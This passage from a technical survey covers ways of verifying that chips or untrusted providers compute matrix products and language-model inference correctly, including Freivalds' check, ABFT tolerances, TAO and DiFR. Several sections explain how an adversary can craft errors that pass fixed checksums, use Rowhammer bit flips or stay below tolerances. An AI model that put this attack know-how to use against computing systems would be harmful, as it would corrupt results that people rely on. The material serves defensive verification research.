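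With k well-chosen sums for every row and column, the undetected errors have (n − k)² dimensions, and the smallest of them changes (k + 1)² entries. More sums therefore force an adversary to change more entries, which might help against a small circuit, but the added arithmetic grows much faster than the protection. A plain set of row and column sums adds 4/n to the arithmetic. At that rate, when n is 4,096, 1,024 sets would take as many operations as the multiplication itself and still leave 9.4 million dimensions of undetected error. Ji and colleagues point out that detecting every error takes n² independent equations, which is equivalent to checking every entry. *Reliable Linear, Sesquilinear and Bijective Operations On Integer Data Streams* (2016) makes the same point about data streams: using as many checksum streams as data streams means doing the work twice, and practical designs tend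 to use just one.

Replacing the sums with something more complicated does not help much either, if the replacement is also fixed and public. The doping trojan that Dubrova and colleagues discuss weakened a random number generator that tested itself each time the chip was switched on. The test fed in a known sequence of inputs and compressed the outputs into a 32-bit signature. A random modification would have about a 1 in 4 billion chance of producing the right signature. But the trojan's designer could simulate different modifications until one matched, which takes about two billion attempts on average and is feasible on ordinary computers. Designing an error that passes a matrix checksum is easier, because it only requires solving a set of linear equations.

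### Hiding the checking function

The remaining premise is that the adversary knows the equations. Wu, Ganesan and colleagues built TPAD around this premise. They explicitly assumed that an adversary who learns any function the checking circuits compute can insert a trojan that those circuits will not detect. In their example, a circuit has four output bits and two check bits. The first check bit records whether the number of ones among outputs 1 and 2 is odd or even, and the second does the same for outputs 3 and 4. Flipping outputs 1 and 2 together changes neither check bit.

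TPAD therefore hides the checking function from the factory. The designers randomly choose which outputs each check bit covers, and they insert switches into the checking circuits. Each switch either passes two wires straight through or crosses them. The operator sets the switches after manufacture, so the factory builds the checking circuits without knowing what they will compute. Each check bit has 64 to 80 switches, which gives it between 2⁶⁴ and 2⁸⁰ possible settings.

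That number overstates the protection if the chip's layout helps an adversary guess the switch settings. By the paper's calculation, an adversary who can guess each switch with 95% accuracy gets all 64 right 3.75% of the time, and all 80 right 1.65% of the time. Some wrong settings might also compute the right function. The paper reports a test of a million wrong settings in one part of a processor, and none did, but a million is a tiny fraction of the 2⁶⁴ possible settings.

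Even if the attacker does not know the code, r check bits miss a large error about once in 2ʳ times. On a simple general-purpose processor, three check bits caught 87.5% of errors and more than doubled the chip's area. Eight caught 99.6% and added 157% or more. A check tailored to the computation added far less area. For a circuit that computes Fourier transforms, the usual check compares the sum of squares before and after the transform. An adversary can defeat this check by rearranging the outputs, so Wu, Ganesan and colleagues replaced it with a weighted sum whose weights the operator loads when the chip starts. The scheme added 7.4% to the area and caught 99% of simulated attacks on the logic.

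### Secret weight checksums

In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) applied the same principle to neural networks, but protected the stored weights rather than the products. An attacker can flip bits in some memory chips by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, a technique called Rowhammer. Ten well-chosen flips reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from around 70% to 0.18%. In earlier work that they cite, 100 random flips reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

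RADAR divides the 8-bit weights into groups, adds up each group, and stores two bits of each sum on the chip. Flipping the top bit of a weight changes it by 128, which shows up in those two bits. But two flips in opposite directions within one group cancel out and go undetected. To prevent this, RADAR uses a secret 16-bit key for each layer to choose which weights to subtract instead of add. It also groups weights that are far apart in memory, and the operator can keep the distance between them secret.

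The RADAR paper tests its scheme against an attacker who knows that it uses checksums but does not know the secrets. The attacker made ten damaging bit flips and ten more to cancel them in the sums. When each group contained neighbouring weights, detection dropped sharply and much of the damage remained. When the weights in each group were scattered, detection stayed close to its usual level. This is some evidence that errors that cancel in a checksum can still do harm, at least in weights.

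An attacker does not need the whole 16-bit key, which Li and colleagues consider sufficient because it has 65,536 possible values. To cancel two flips in the same group, the attacker only needs to know whether the key gives those two weights the same sign, and a guess is right half the time. Ten independent pairs would all cancel about once in a thousand attempts. *Bit-Flipping Attack Exploration and Countermeasure in 5G Network* (2025) reports similar odds for additive checksums on encrypted messages. An attacker who cannot read the message succeeds about half the time with two flips, and the success rate falls exponentially with more flips.

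The scheme is also weaker if the key repeats. A group of 512 weights would use a 16-bit key 32 times, so weights 16 places apart in the group would always have the same sign, and the attacker would not need to guess. Most of the protection would then come from keeping the grouping secret. The experiments used a distance equal to the group size, plus an offset of 3, and an operator who copied those published settings would reveal much of that secret.

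No published analysis of RADAR's key seems to exist, but later work has criticised other parts of the scheme. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) notes that an attacker can evade RADAR by leaving the top bits unchanged. Li and colleagues had anticipated this and found that an attack on the next bit down needs around 30 flips instead of 10, and that a third stored bit detects it. *HASHTAG* (2021) replaces the sums with a secret nonlinear function, which always detects a change to a single weight and has a 1 in 256 chance of missing changes to several weights in a layer.

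*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) uses a secret permutation to decide which weights share an error-correcting codeword, to protect against deliberate errors. In tests with 500 targeted flips, grouping neighbouring weights left between 9 and 49 codewords beyond repair, while the secret permutation left none in five of six settings. The paper's mathematical guarantee covers only an attacker who chooses the flips without knowing the permutation.

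RADAR and SANAI both assume that the attacker can reach the memory but not the secrets on the chip. A trojan inside the chip may be able to read those secrets or interfere with the comparison. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did the latter in *BITSHIELD* by flipping a single bit of a program.

A fixed secret has an even more basic problem in a matrix checksum, because data on the chip can reveal it. Suppose the operator replaces the column of ones, e, with a column of secret weights, r, and compares C′r with A(Br). If the chip carries the checksum, it holds both B and Br. When B is square and invertible, these determine r, so a single product reveals the secret. An adversary who knows r can again choose an error matrix E with Er = 0, which the check accepts. The operator therefore needs a new random vector for each check and must keep it from the chip until the chip returns its product.

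## Freivalds' check with secret random vectors

In 1977, seven years before Huang and Abraham published their checksums, Rusins Freivalds published a check that draws a new random vector each time. The same upper bound on the probability of a miss applies to every error, including one chosen by an adversary who knows how the check works but not which vector the operator will draw.

### The algorithm and its proof

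Suppose a chip returns C′ as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. To check it, the operator draws a column r of n random numbers and compares A(Br) with C′r, which are equal if the product is correct. The check takes three matrix-vector products, or about 6n² operations, while the multiplication itself takes 2n³. In the simplest version, each entry of r is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An ordinary row checksum is the same calculation with every entry of r fixed at one.

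Let E = C′ − AB be the error. The check accepts C′ exactly when Er = 0, and for a wrong product this happens with a probability of at most 1/2:

1. If C′ is wrong, E has at least one nonzero entry. Call it e, and suppose it is in row i and column j.
2. Entry i of Er equals s + e·rⱼ, where s is the sum of all the other terms in that row.
3. Draw every entry of r except rⱼ. This settles the value of s.
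4. The last entry, rⱼ, is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so entry i of Er is equally likely to be s or s + e. These two numbers differ, so at most one of them is zero.

The proof assumes nothing about E except that it is nonzero and does not depend on r. Repeating the check with k independent vectors therefore misses an error with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a thousand for 10 rounds and one in a million for 20.

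The example from Ji and colleagues in the previous section, in which the chip swapped the two columns of a product, shows how Freivalds' check differs from a fixed checksum. A has rows (2, 3) and (3, 4), and B has rows (1, −6) and (1, 6). The chip returns rows (6, 5) and (6, 7), so the error has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

| r | Br | A(Br) | C′r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
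| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (5, 7) | (6, 6) | Caught |
| (0, 1) | (−6, 6) | (6, 6) | (5, 7) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (−5, 7) | (11, 13) | (11, 13) | Missed |

Two of the four vectors miss the error. One is all zeros, which misses every error, and the other is all ones, which an ordinary row checksum always uses. With random vectors, the same swap has a 1 in 1,024 chance of going undetected in ten rounds.

Against random faults, a single round with 0s and 1s is worse than an ordinary checksum. A single wrong entry in column j goes undetected whenever rⱼ is 0, while a plain row sum would always reveal it in exact arithmetic. Drawing the entries of r from a wider range makes misses less likely. If the matrices contain integers, the operator can do the check in a finite field F, such as the integers modulo a large prime. In step 4, rⱼ then has |F| equally likely values, and s + e·rⱼ is zero for exactly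 one of them, so the miss probability is at most 1/|F|. The column swap reaches this limit because it passes the check exactly when the two entries of r are equal. With a prime near 2²⁴, one round misses a wrong product with probability at most about 1 in 17 million. A similar guarantee with 0s and 1s would take 24 rounds.

### What the operator has to keep from the adversary

The chip must return C′ before anything on it can read r. Otherwise an adversary could, for example, add d·r₂ to the first entry of a row of C′ and subtract d·r₁ from the second, which leaves the row's weighted sum unchanged for any d.

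The product also has to stay the same after the check. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, list an attack in which a compromised host swaps the data in a buffer between the check and its use. In their design, a small trusted circuit beside the GPU's cache freezes the bytes the GPU submitted before drawing its random challenges, and later uses those same bytes. Their circuit checks encoded values in private inference rather than plain matrix products, but an operator who uses Freivalds' check faces the same timing problem.

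The second requirement is that r be unpredictable. If the adversary knows the seed of the generator that produces r, the check is equivalent to a fixed checksum, and adding rounds helps no more than adding fixed checksums would. The doping trojan in the previous section weakened a random number generator, so the source of r needs protection too.

Finally, the adversary must not be able to tamper with the comparison or the calculations that lead to it. A compromised chip that computes A(Br) and C′r to check its own product could return two matching vectors even if the product is wrong.

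### Gaussian vectors for floating-point numbers

For floating-point numbers, Ji and colleagues propose drawing the entries of r from a standard normal distribution. In exact arithmetic, this would make the miss probability zero, because the vectors that satisfy Er = 0 form a subspace with fewer than n dimensions, and a normally distributed vector falls in such a subspace with probability zero.

With a tolerance of ε, the check accepts C′ if every entry of Er lies between −ε and ε. Each of these entries is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers, so it is also normal, with mean 0. Its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in that row. Let σ be the largest of these standard deviations. The whole check can pass only if that row passes, so

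miss probability ≤ 2Φ(ε/σ) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. For large errors, the limit is close to 0.8 × ε/σ.

| Error size σ | Limit for one round | Limit for three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Half the tolerance | 95% | 87% |
| Equal to the tolerance | 68% | 32% |
| 10 times the tolerance | 8.0% | 0.05% |
| 100 times the tolerance | 0.80% | 0.00005% |

Positive and negative errors no longer cancel, because σ depends on their squares. If an adversary adds d to one entry of a row and subtracts d from another, the plain row sum does not change, but σ is 1.4 times d. An adversary can therefore reliably hide only small errors. The adversary's best strategy is to make the errors in all rows proportional to one another, so that the rows pass or fail together and the miss probability reaches the limit.

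Ji and colleagues prove the result as a theorem but report no experiments. They also assume a single known bound ε on rounding error, whereas an operator has to find a suitable tolerance for each product.

### Measured overhead and detection

*Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026), a single-author preprint with public code and logs, measured the overhead of ten rounds of Freivalds' check on an Apple M5, an AMD MI300X and an NVIDIA H100, using 32-bit numbers. In the table below, the second column gives the share of extra arithmetic, 30/n, and the columns after it give measured times. The last column comes from a separate H100 run that processed the ten vectors one at a time.

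| n | Extra arithmetic | M5 | MI300X | H100 | H100, one vector at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.9% | 27.8% | 330% | 185% | 1,312% |
| 2,048 | 1.5% | 16.6% | 87.1% | 42.8% | 273% |
| 4,096 | 0.73% | 5.3% | 14.3% | 8.1% | 55% |
| 8,192 | 0.37% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 2.5% | 16% |
| 16,384 | 0.18% | 0.92% | 1.25% | 1.06% | 7.1% |
| 32,768 | 0.09% | Not measured | 0.59% | 0.48% | 3.2% |

As with ordinary checksums, the check takes longer than its operation count suggests because it spends much of its time waiting for memory. Processing one vector at a time means rereading all three matrices for every vector. Veit's faster version places the ten vectors side by side in an n × 10 matrix and computes three thin matrix products. The arithmetic is the same, but on the H100 this version is six to seven times faster at most sizes. The overhead is lowest on the M5 at most sizes, probably because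 the full product is slower there, so the check adds proportionally less time.

The bfloat16 figures are more relevant to training. In that format, the full product runs much faster but the thin ones speed up less, so the overhead at n = 32,768 rises to 1.55% on the MI300X and 2.69% on the H100. Veit expects the overhead to keep halving each time n doubles. By the same rule, it would be about 11% on the H100 at n = 8,192, a more typical width for a large language model.

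Veit also tested detection by changing a single entry of a product by various amounts, using 20 rounds and 40 trials for each amount on each chip. The check never caught errors of half the tolerance or less. It caught 60% of errors equal to the tolerance on the M5 and 82% on the other two chips, and it caught every error of 1.5 times the tolerance or more. A repeat with larger matrices on the MI300X and H100 gave the same pattern, although the check caught about 50% of errors equal to the tolerance. With 20 rounds, the random vectors should miss an error by chance only about once in a million times, so the tolerance almost entirely determines which errors go undetected, and an adversary who knows the tolerance can keep errors just below it.

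There is little evidence on false alarms. Veit found none in 500 checks of correct products on the H100, with n = 4,096 and 40 rounds. That makes a false alarm rate above about 0.6% unlikely, but it is too few checks to establish the rate of around one in 10 million that the hypothetical fleet in the first section needed.

In these tests, the GPU appears to have checked its own matrix products. This setup is suitable for measuring overhead and finding defects, but not for catching a trojan on the same GPU.

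### Why the check saves nothing on one token

When a model generates text for a single user, each weight matrix W multiplies one row x, and the chip returns one row y. The check compares yr with x(Wr), where r is the secret random vector. If W is square, computing Wr takes as much arithmetic as computing xW, so a trusted checker gains nothing over recomputing xW directly.

One remedy is to wait until the chip has returned the rows for many tokens and check them together. The checker draws a random coefficient for each token, multiplies that token's input and output rows by it, and sums the input rows and the output rows separately. If X and Y are the stacked inputs and outputs and c is the row of coefficients, the checker tests whether (cX)W = cY. This is Freivalds' check with the random vector on the left, and it uses W only once for the whole batch. For a response of 128 tokens and a weight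 matrix of 8,192 × 32,768, the check adds about 0.8% to the arithmetic. However, the user may have read the response before the check finishes. A server that generates text for many users at once already has a batch of rows at every step, so it has less need to wait.

Training also uses large batches. For the product in the first section, with 4,096 tokens and the same weight matrix, one round of the check with a fresh vector adds about 0.04% to the arithmetic.

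### Precomputing a secret vector

For inference, *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) avoids the repeated work by computing Wr in advance. Its trusted checker is an enclave, a protected part of an Intel processor that other software on the machine cannot read. The enclave stores r and Wr, sends each matrix product to an untrusted GPU, and computes the nonlinear steps itself. To check a product, it compares yr with x(Wr), which takes one multiplication for each number in x and y.

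This works only because the weights stay the same and the vector stays secret. The enclave converts inputs and weights to integers modulo 2²⁴ − 3, which reduced accuracy by at most about half a percentage point on the image classifiers tested. It uses two secret vectors, with entries between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹, so the probability of missing an error in one layer is at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in 1.1 trillion.

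Tramèr and Boneh show that using the same secret for q checks raises the chance of accepting a wrong result at most q-fold. A 50-layer network can therefore reuse one pair of vectors throughout, and that chance is still less than 1 in 22 billion.

The q-fold limit accounts for an adversary who tries a different error each time and learns from every alarm. Correct results pass whatever the secret is, so they reveal nothing about it. If the operator draws new vectors after each alarm, the first error against each new secret has the original chance of passing, however many correct results came before it. But an error that passes once will keep passing until the operator changes the secret, because the condition it satisfies does not depend on the input. Drawing new vectors for every check would test a repeated error against a new draw each time.

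On VGG16, a large image classifier, this arrangement processed up to 20.3 times as many images per second as running everything in the enclave. The gain was 6.6 to 14.4 times for the ResNet family of networks and 3.6 times for MobileNet, which does much less arithmetic per layer. The enclave is a slow baseline, and on MobileNet it processed 16 images per second alone, while the unchecked GPU processed 900. A gain of 3.6 times therefore gives about 58 images per second, roughly a sixteenth of the GPU's unchecked speed. The bottleneck was the enclave, which also had to receive every intermediate result. The GPU accounted for at most 10% of the running time. These measurements used a desktop processor whose protected memory was limited to 128 MB, so they are a poor guide to the overhead on newer hardware.

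Precomputing Wr does not suit training, because every update changes W and makes the stored product out of date. Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem and suggested checking very large batches together.

### Checking one token without a stored secret

Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, object that Slalom's reused secret leaks information over repeated queries. Their method needs no secret in advance and lets a person with an ordinary computer check the work of an untrusted server running a public language model.

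The construction starts with a random vector that has only t nonzero entries. If W has m outputs, the checker then needs only t columns of W instead of all m, which takes far less work. But if the server changes a single output, the vector will probably have a zero at that position, and the check will miss the change. With t = 31 and m = 16,384, this happens 99.8% of the time.

An error-correcting code solves this problem by spreading every error out. The code is a public matrix G that turns the m outputs into a longer list of N numbers. It ensures that even one wrong output changes at least a fixed fraction δ of the list. The method then works as follows:

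1. Before any requests arrive, someone computes WG, the encoded weights, and publishes them. Anyone can verify this step, because W and G are both public.
2. The server receives x and returns y.
3. The checker encodes the returned outputs by computing yG, which is fast for a suitable code.
4. The checker draws t random positions in the list and a random nonzero weight for each. It computes the weighted sum of yG at those positions, computes the same sum from x and the matching columns of WG, and compares the two.

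A wrong y can pass in two ways. All t positions may fall where the error left the list unchanged, which has a probability of at most (1 − δ)ᵗ. Otherwise, the weighted errors may happen to cancel, which has a probability of at most 1/(|F| − 1). The miss probability for one round is at most the sum of the two. Merbaum and colleagues use δ = 1/2, t = 31 and a field of about two billion numbers, so one round misses at most about once in a billion attempts, and two rounds once in a billion billion. (They also have to allow for a small chance that a randomly generated code falls short of δ = 1/2.)

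In a test on a single processor thread, the server took 135 milliseconds to multiply a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix by a vector, while verification took just under 4 milliseconds. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, both took about a quarter of a millisecond, so verification saved no time. Encoding the largest matrix took more than two minutes, but each model needs to be encoded only once. The encoded matrix in this test contained eight times as many numbers as the original, and Merbaum and colleagues acknowledge that storage is a key bottleneck.

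They then tested complete language models, with the user's computer recalculating the nonlinear steps and checking the server's matrix products. A laptop and a desktop with a 16 GB graphics card generated text from Qwen3-32B 81 to 270 times faster than by running the model locally. The local baseline was very slow because the model did not fit in either computer's memory. With Llama 4, a 400-billion-parameter model that neither computer could run on its own, the laptop produced 7 to 15 tokens per second and the desktop 24 to 33. Merbaum and colleagues compare this with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that produces a cryptographic proof of the whole computation and reportedly needs 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove a single token from the same model.

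These speeds depend on converting the inputs and weights of every matrix product to integers. With this conversion, a standard measure of how well the models predict text changed by at most 0.04% for the two Qwen models tested and 0.2% for Llama 4. Using integers also means the check needs no tolerance within which an adversary could hide a small error.

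## Rounding error and the tolerance every check must allow

Converting a network to integers removes rounding error, but most large models train and run in floating point. In floating point, the two sides of a checksum or Freivalds' check usually differ slightly, even on a perfect chip. Making the arithmetic repeatable does not remove this difference, because each side would still have its own rounding error, the same one every time. A floating-point check therefore needs a tolerance unless it repeats the original computation and rounds every intermediate number in the same way.

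### The worst-case bound

A floating-point operation returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ is at most u in size. The value of u, the unit roundoff, is 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) for 32-bit numbers, or float32, and 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004) for bfloat16. To compute a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ, the chip rounds each product once and then performs n − 1 additions, so no term goes through more than n roundings. In the worst case they all push the result the same way, which gives the standard bound:

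error ≤ nu/(1 − nu) × (|a₁b₁| + … + |aₙbₙ|)

The formula holds only when nu is below 1. At n = 8,192, nu is about 0.0005 in float32, so the error is at most 0.049% of the sum of the absolute values. In bfloat16, nu is 32, so the formula gives no bound.

Modern accelerators avoid this problem by adding up the products of bfloat16 inputs in float32 and rounding to bfloat16 once at the end, as *V-ABFT* explains. The worst-case error is then roughly the float32 bound plus one rounding error of at most 0.4% of the result.

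The table below applies these bounds to matrices with entries spread evenly between −1 and 1, like those in Khosla's tests. At n = 8,192, a typical entry of the product has a magnitude of about 30 because positive and negative terms mostly cancel, but the absolute values of its terms add up to about 2,048.

| Arithmetic | Bound on the error in an entry of about 30 |
|---|---|
| float32, worst case | 1.0 |
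| float32, probabilistic | 0.044 |
| bfloat16 inputs, float32 sums, one final rounding, worst case | 1.06 |
| bfloat16 at every step | None |

The probabilistic bound assumes that rounding errors are independent and average zero, so they mostly cancel. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking work done on someone else's hardware, replaces nu with about 4u√n, which holds for each sum with a probability of at least 99.93%.

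A worst-case bound needs no testing and never flags a chip that rounds according to the standard. But for a checksum, which adds up thousands of entries, it gives a tolerance 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than the actual mismatch, according to *V-ABFT*.

### Thresholds fitted to past runs

An operator can set a much tighter tolerance by running many correct products, recording the mismatches, and allowing slightly more than the largest. *V-ABFT* combines this approach with a formula that uses the mean, maximum and minimum of each row of the inputs to estimate how much the two versions of a row sum could differ in each new product. It then multiplies the estimate by a coefficient that the operator measures once for each type of chip and number format. The paper recommends measuring the coefficient by running 100,000 trials and adding 20% to the largest relative mismatch.

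| Method | Tolerance as a multiple of the actual mismatch |
|---|---|
| Worst-case analysis | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| A-ABFT, a probabilistic method from 2014 | About 160 to 4,200 |
| *V-ABFT*, 32-bit and 64-bit numbers | 7 to 20 |
| *V-ABFT*, bfloat16 | 48 to 158 |

Even with the tightest of these tolerances, a check can miss fairly large errors in a big matrix. *V-ABFT* reports tests that flipped one particular exponent bit, making an entry 16 times too large or too small. With normally distributed inputs, the check caught 73% of these flips in a 128 × 256 product with n = 1,024, 40% when n rose to 4,096, and none when all three dimensions were 4,096.

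Checking the sums before the final rounding to 16 bits makes a bigger difference than improving the formula. It reduces the ordinary mismatch from about a thousandth of the checksum to about a millionth, so the check can detect errors roughly 1,000 times smaller. The check must be built into the multiplication program, because the float32 sums never reach memory.

Fitted thresholds carry no guarantee. *V-ABFT* had no false alarms in 100,000 trials of each configuration, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 33,000, and the hypothetical fleet in the first section needed about 1 in 10 million. A new chip or software library can also change the rounding enough to cause false alarms, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their own thresholds.

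### Norm bounds

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a limit without a second sum. It states that |a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ| is never larger than the norm of a times the norm of b, where the norm of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. Each entry of a matrix product is such a sum, so an entry whose absolute value is above the limit must be wrong. The operator can compute the norms of the weights in advance.

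This limit bounds the size of the result, so it can be far from the correct value. In the example above, each norm is about 52 and the limit is about 2,731, roughly 90 times a typical entry.

Norm bounds nevertheless did well in a recent test. In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) compared them with *V-ABFT* checksums on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each run they chose a random layer and a random 64 × 64 block of its output, then flipped the same bit in 1, 2, 64 or 256 entries. They ran 8,000 injections for each combination of model, method and dataset. On average, norm bounds detected 99% as many faults as checksums, and neither method raised a false alarm.

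| | Checksums | Norm bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected in ordinary layers, relative to checksums | 100% | 99% |
| Faults detected in the expert router, relative to checksums | 100% | 55% |
| Overhead of the check, excluding the setting of tolerances | About 6–13% | Below 5%, near zero for the larger models |

The overheads are averages over batches of 1 to 64 requests. In batches of 64, checksums and norm bounds had similar overheads, so a busy server would save less by choosing the method with the lower average.

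Checksums remained clearly better at the router of Mixtral-8x7B. Each layer of this model has eight alternative sets of weights, called experts, and the router scores them to decide which ones process each token. A small error can change the decision without pushing any score near the norm limit. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the checksum tolerance is tighter here because each row has only eight entries to sum.

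The 99% figure probably overstates how well norm bounds would work on defective chips. A flipped exponent bit can make a number very large, which norm bounds and checksums both detect easily. But a norm bound can never flag a zero, and zeros made up half of the corrupted values in the GPU simulation by Tung and colleagues. Checksums can detect zeros if enough of them fall in one row.

Both methods also missed some faults that changed the generated text. Language models store the rows of K and V for earlier tokens and reuse them for every later token, so a small error in one row can have repeated effects. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned this storage off, fewer faults changed the text.

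### Small errors that add up

In Veit's tests, errors well below the tolerance always passed the check, so an adversary could make some deliberate changes undetected. Whether such errors matter depends largely on whether their effects add up.

Suppose a token's score depends equally on 8,192 numbers, and each of them changes by the same small amount. If the signs are random, as with ordinary rounding, most of the changes cancel and the score moves about 90 times as far as a single change would move it, compared with 8,192 times as far if someone chooses every sign to raise the score. Over 10,000 training steps, errors that always push a weight in the same direction add up to about 100 times as much as random errors of the same size, unless training corrects them.

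Rounding does not reliably remove these errors either. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 30 are 0.125 apart. Adding 0.01 to many entries of this size before the final rounding leaves about 92% of the rounded values unchanged and raises the other 8% by 0.125, so the average shift is still 0.01.

Small errors are most likely to change a model's output when its top two scores are nearly equal, and they have no visible effect on the choice when the gap is wide. Someone who controls the weights can create narrow gaps on purpose. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) reports experiments on image models with five types of NVIDIA GPU, in which ordinary numerical differences between the GPUs changed the behaviour of some specially prepared models. The attack modifies the model and the chips work correctly, but it shows that errors the size of rounding can change the output.

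The number format strongly affects how much an adversary can change without being detected. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) examines deliberate changes to a model's intermediate results. In bfloat16, these changes were within or near the range of differences between honest runs, so almost no threshold could separate the two without many false alarms. In float32, the differences between honest runs were orders of magnitude smaller than the smallest deliberate changes.

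These attacks are probably easier for a dishonest cloud provider than for a hardware trojan. Choosing the best signs for the errors requires the gradient of the score for each input, which takes about as much computation as a backward pass. A hardware trojan would need a fixed pattern of small errors that works for many inputs.

### TAO: narrowing a dispute to one operation

Yao and colleagues designed TAO for users who send work to a provider they do not trust. It divides a model into operators, which are single steps such as a matrix product or a softmax, and sets a separate tolerance for each. The models they tested had between 1,000 and 5,000 operators. The process has five steps:

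1. The model's owner publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the weights and the sequence of operators, along with fitted thresholds for every operator.
2. The provider runs the model and publishes a fingerprint of the input and output.
3. A challenger can run the model again, and opens a dispute if the results differ by more than the thresholds allow.
4. The provider splits the computation into consecutive parts and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger selects the first part whose output is outside the thresholds. Both sides accept everything before it, so they agree on its inputs. They then split that part again, and continue until one operator is left.
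5. If the provider's result for that operator violates the theoretical rounding bound, the provider loses. If it is within the bound, a committee reruns the operator and votes according to the fitted thresholds, which are tighter.

Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU and recorded the whole distribution of differences between GPUs for each operator. They then multiplied that distribution by three to get the thresholds.

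A dispute takes 11 to 13 rounds if each round splits the computation in two. The challenger recomputes a smaller part in each round, so the whole dispute takes between 0.39 and 1.24 times the arithmetic of one forward pass. On the language model Qwen3-8B, the provider's overhead was only 0.3%, but this includes only the settings that make its software more repeatable. It excludes the challenger's rerun, which is needed to detect the error. Rerunning every request would roughly double the computation, so TAO relies on occasional challenges and audits, with financial penalties for cheating.

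Yao and colleagues also attacked their own system with a simulated adversary that knew the model, the input and all the tolerances. The adversary used gradients to choose small changes throughout the network that would make the model switch to a particular wrong answer. They made 1,250 attempts per model against the fitted thresholds and 2,500 against the theoretical bounds. The ranges in the table cover five groups of target answers, from those the model gave a high probability before the attack to those it gave a low one.

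| Model | Success within fitted thresholds | Success within probabilistic bounds | Success within worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text classifier) | 0% | 0% | 14.6–58.6% |
| ResNet-152 (image classifier) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B (language model) | 0% | 0.6–2.4% | 6.4–12.6% |

The worst-case bound is therefore mathematically sound but unsafe as the only test. Within the fitted thresholds, the failed attacks closed at most 4.2% of the gap between the original answer and the target on average. The thresholds also caused no disputes in 1,000 honest runs.

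These experiments used float32, but large language models commonly run in bfloat16. The results in *Trusting What You Cannot See* suggest that the same thresholds would offer much less protection in that format. Honest runs can also give different answers when two scores are nearly tied, so Yao and colleagues propose setting a tie-breaking rule in advance.

### DiFR: comparing many tokens

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks the text that a language model produces. If the provider and the verifier used exactly the same hardware and suitable software, the verifier could rerun the model and require identical results. But providers often mix GPU types and software, so DiFR looks for differences too large or too frequent to be ordinary noise.

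A language model usually picks each token partly at random. Many systems do this by adding a random number to every token's score and choosing the highest total. If the provider reveals the seed of its random number generator, the verifier can add the same random numbers to its own scores, and over 98% of tokens then match. When a token differs, DiFR measures how far the provider's token scores below the verifier's preferred token. A gap of 0.1 could easily come from rounding, while a gap of 5 is suspicious. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

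The verifier can process the whole text at once instead of generating it token by token, which is often three to five times faster. The provider does no extra work.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with about a million tokens per configuration. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model with the most variation between honest runs. The scores measure how well DiFR separates honest from faulty batches when at most 1% of honest batches raise an alarm. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

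| Tokens | Wrong random seed | Weights cut to 4 bits | Stored K and V cut to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.50 |

When the honest runs came from different GPU types, DiFR never detected the slight change in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. The natural variation among those runs hid the change. When the provider and verifier used the same GPU type and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

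A second version, Activation-DiFR, needs far fewer tokens. The provider also sends a few weighted sums of the model's activations, using random coefficients that both sides know, and the verifier compares them with its own. On the same model, this method distinguished runs with 4-bit weights from honest runs with a score of 0.985 after two tokens. But the provider knows the coefficients before it computes the sums, so a compromised chip could choose an error that leaves the sums unchanged, as with any fixed checksum.

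Averaging works well for a fault that affects every token slightly, but it can hide a rare one. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that replaced 1% of token choices with a random pick from the two most likely tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap failed to reveal the bug, but a score that counted only the largest gaps detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

A hardware trojan that changes a single important token would be harder still to detect. Even in honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the verifier's own calculation entirely ruled out about 4 in 10,000 of the generated tokens. A verifier that flagged every such token would raise a false alarm about once every 2,500 tokens.

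## Computation that matrix checksums do not cover

Even with an ideal tolerance, checksums and Freivalds' check test only matrix products. Between the products, a language model looks up, normalises, exponentiates, rounds and compares numbers. An error in one of these steps can change the output even when the chip computes every matrix product correctly.

### One token's path through the model

A token enters the model as an integer, which is the index of the table row that holds the token's list of D numbers. The chip reads this row without any multiplication, so no matrix checksum covers the lookup. An addressing fault could return another token's row, and a sum stored with each row would not reveal the error, because the wrong row would still match its own sum.

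The table follows the token from there to the choice of the next token, then adds the extra work of training.

| Step | Does a matrix checksum cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding lookup | No | It is a memory read |
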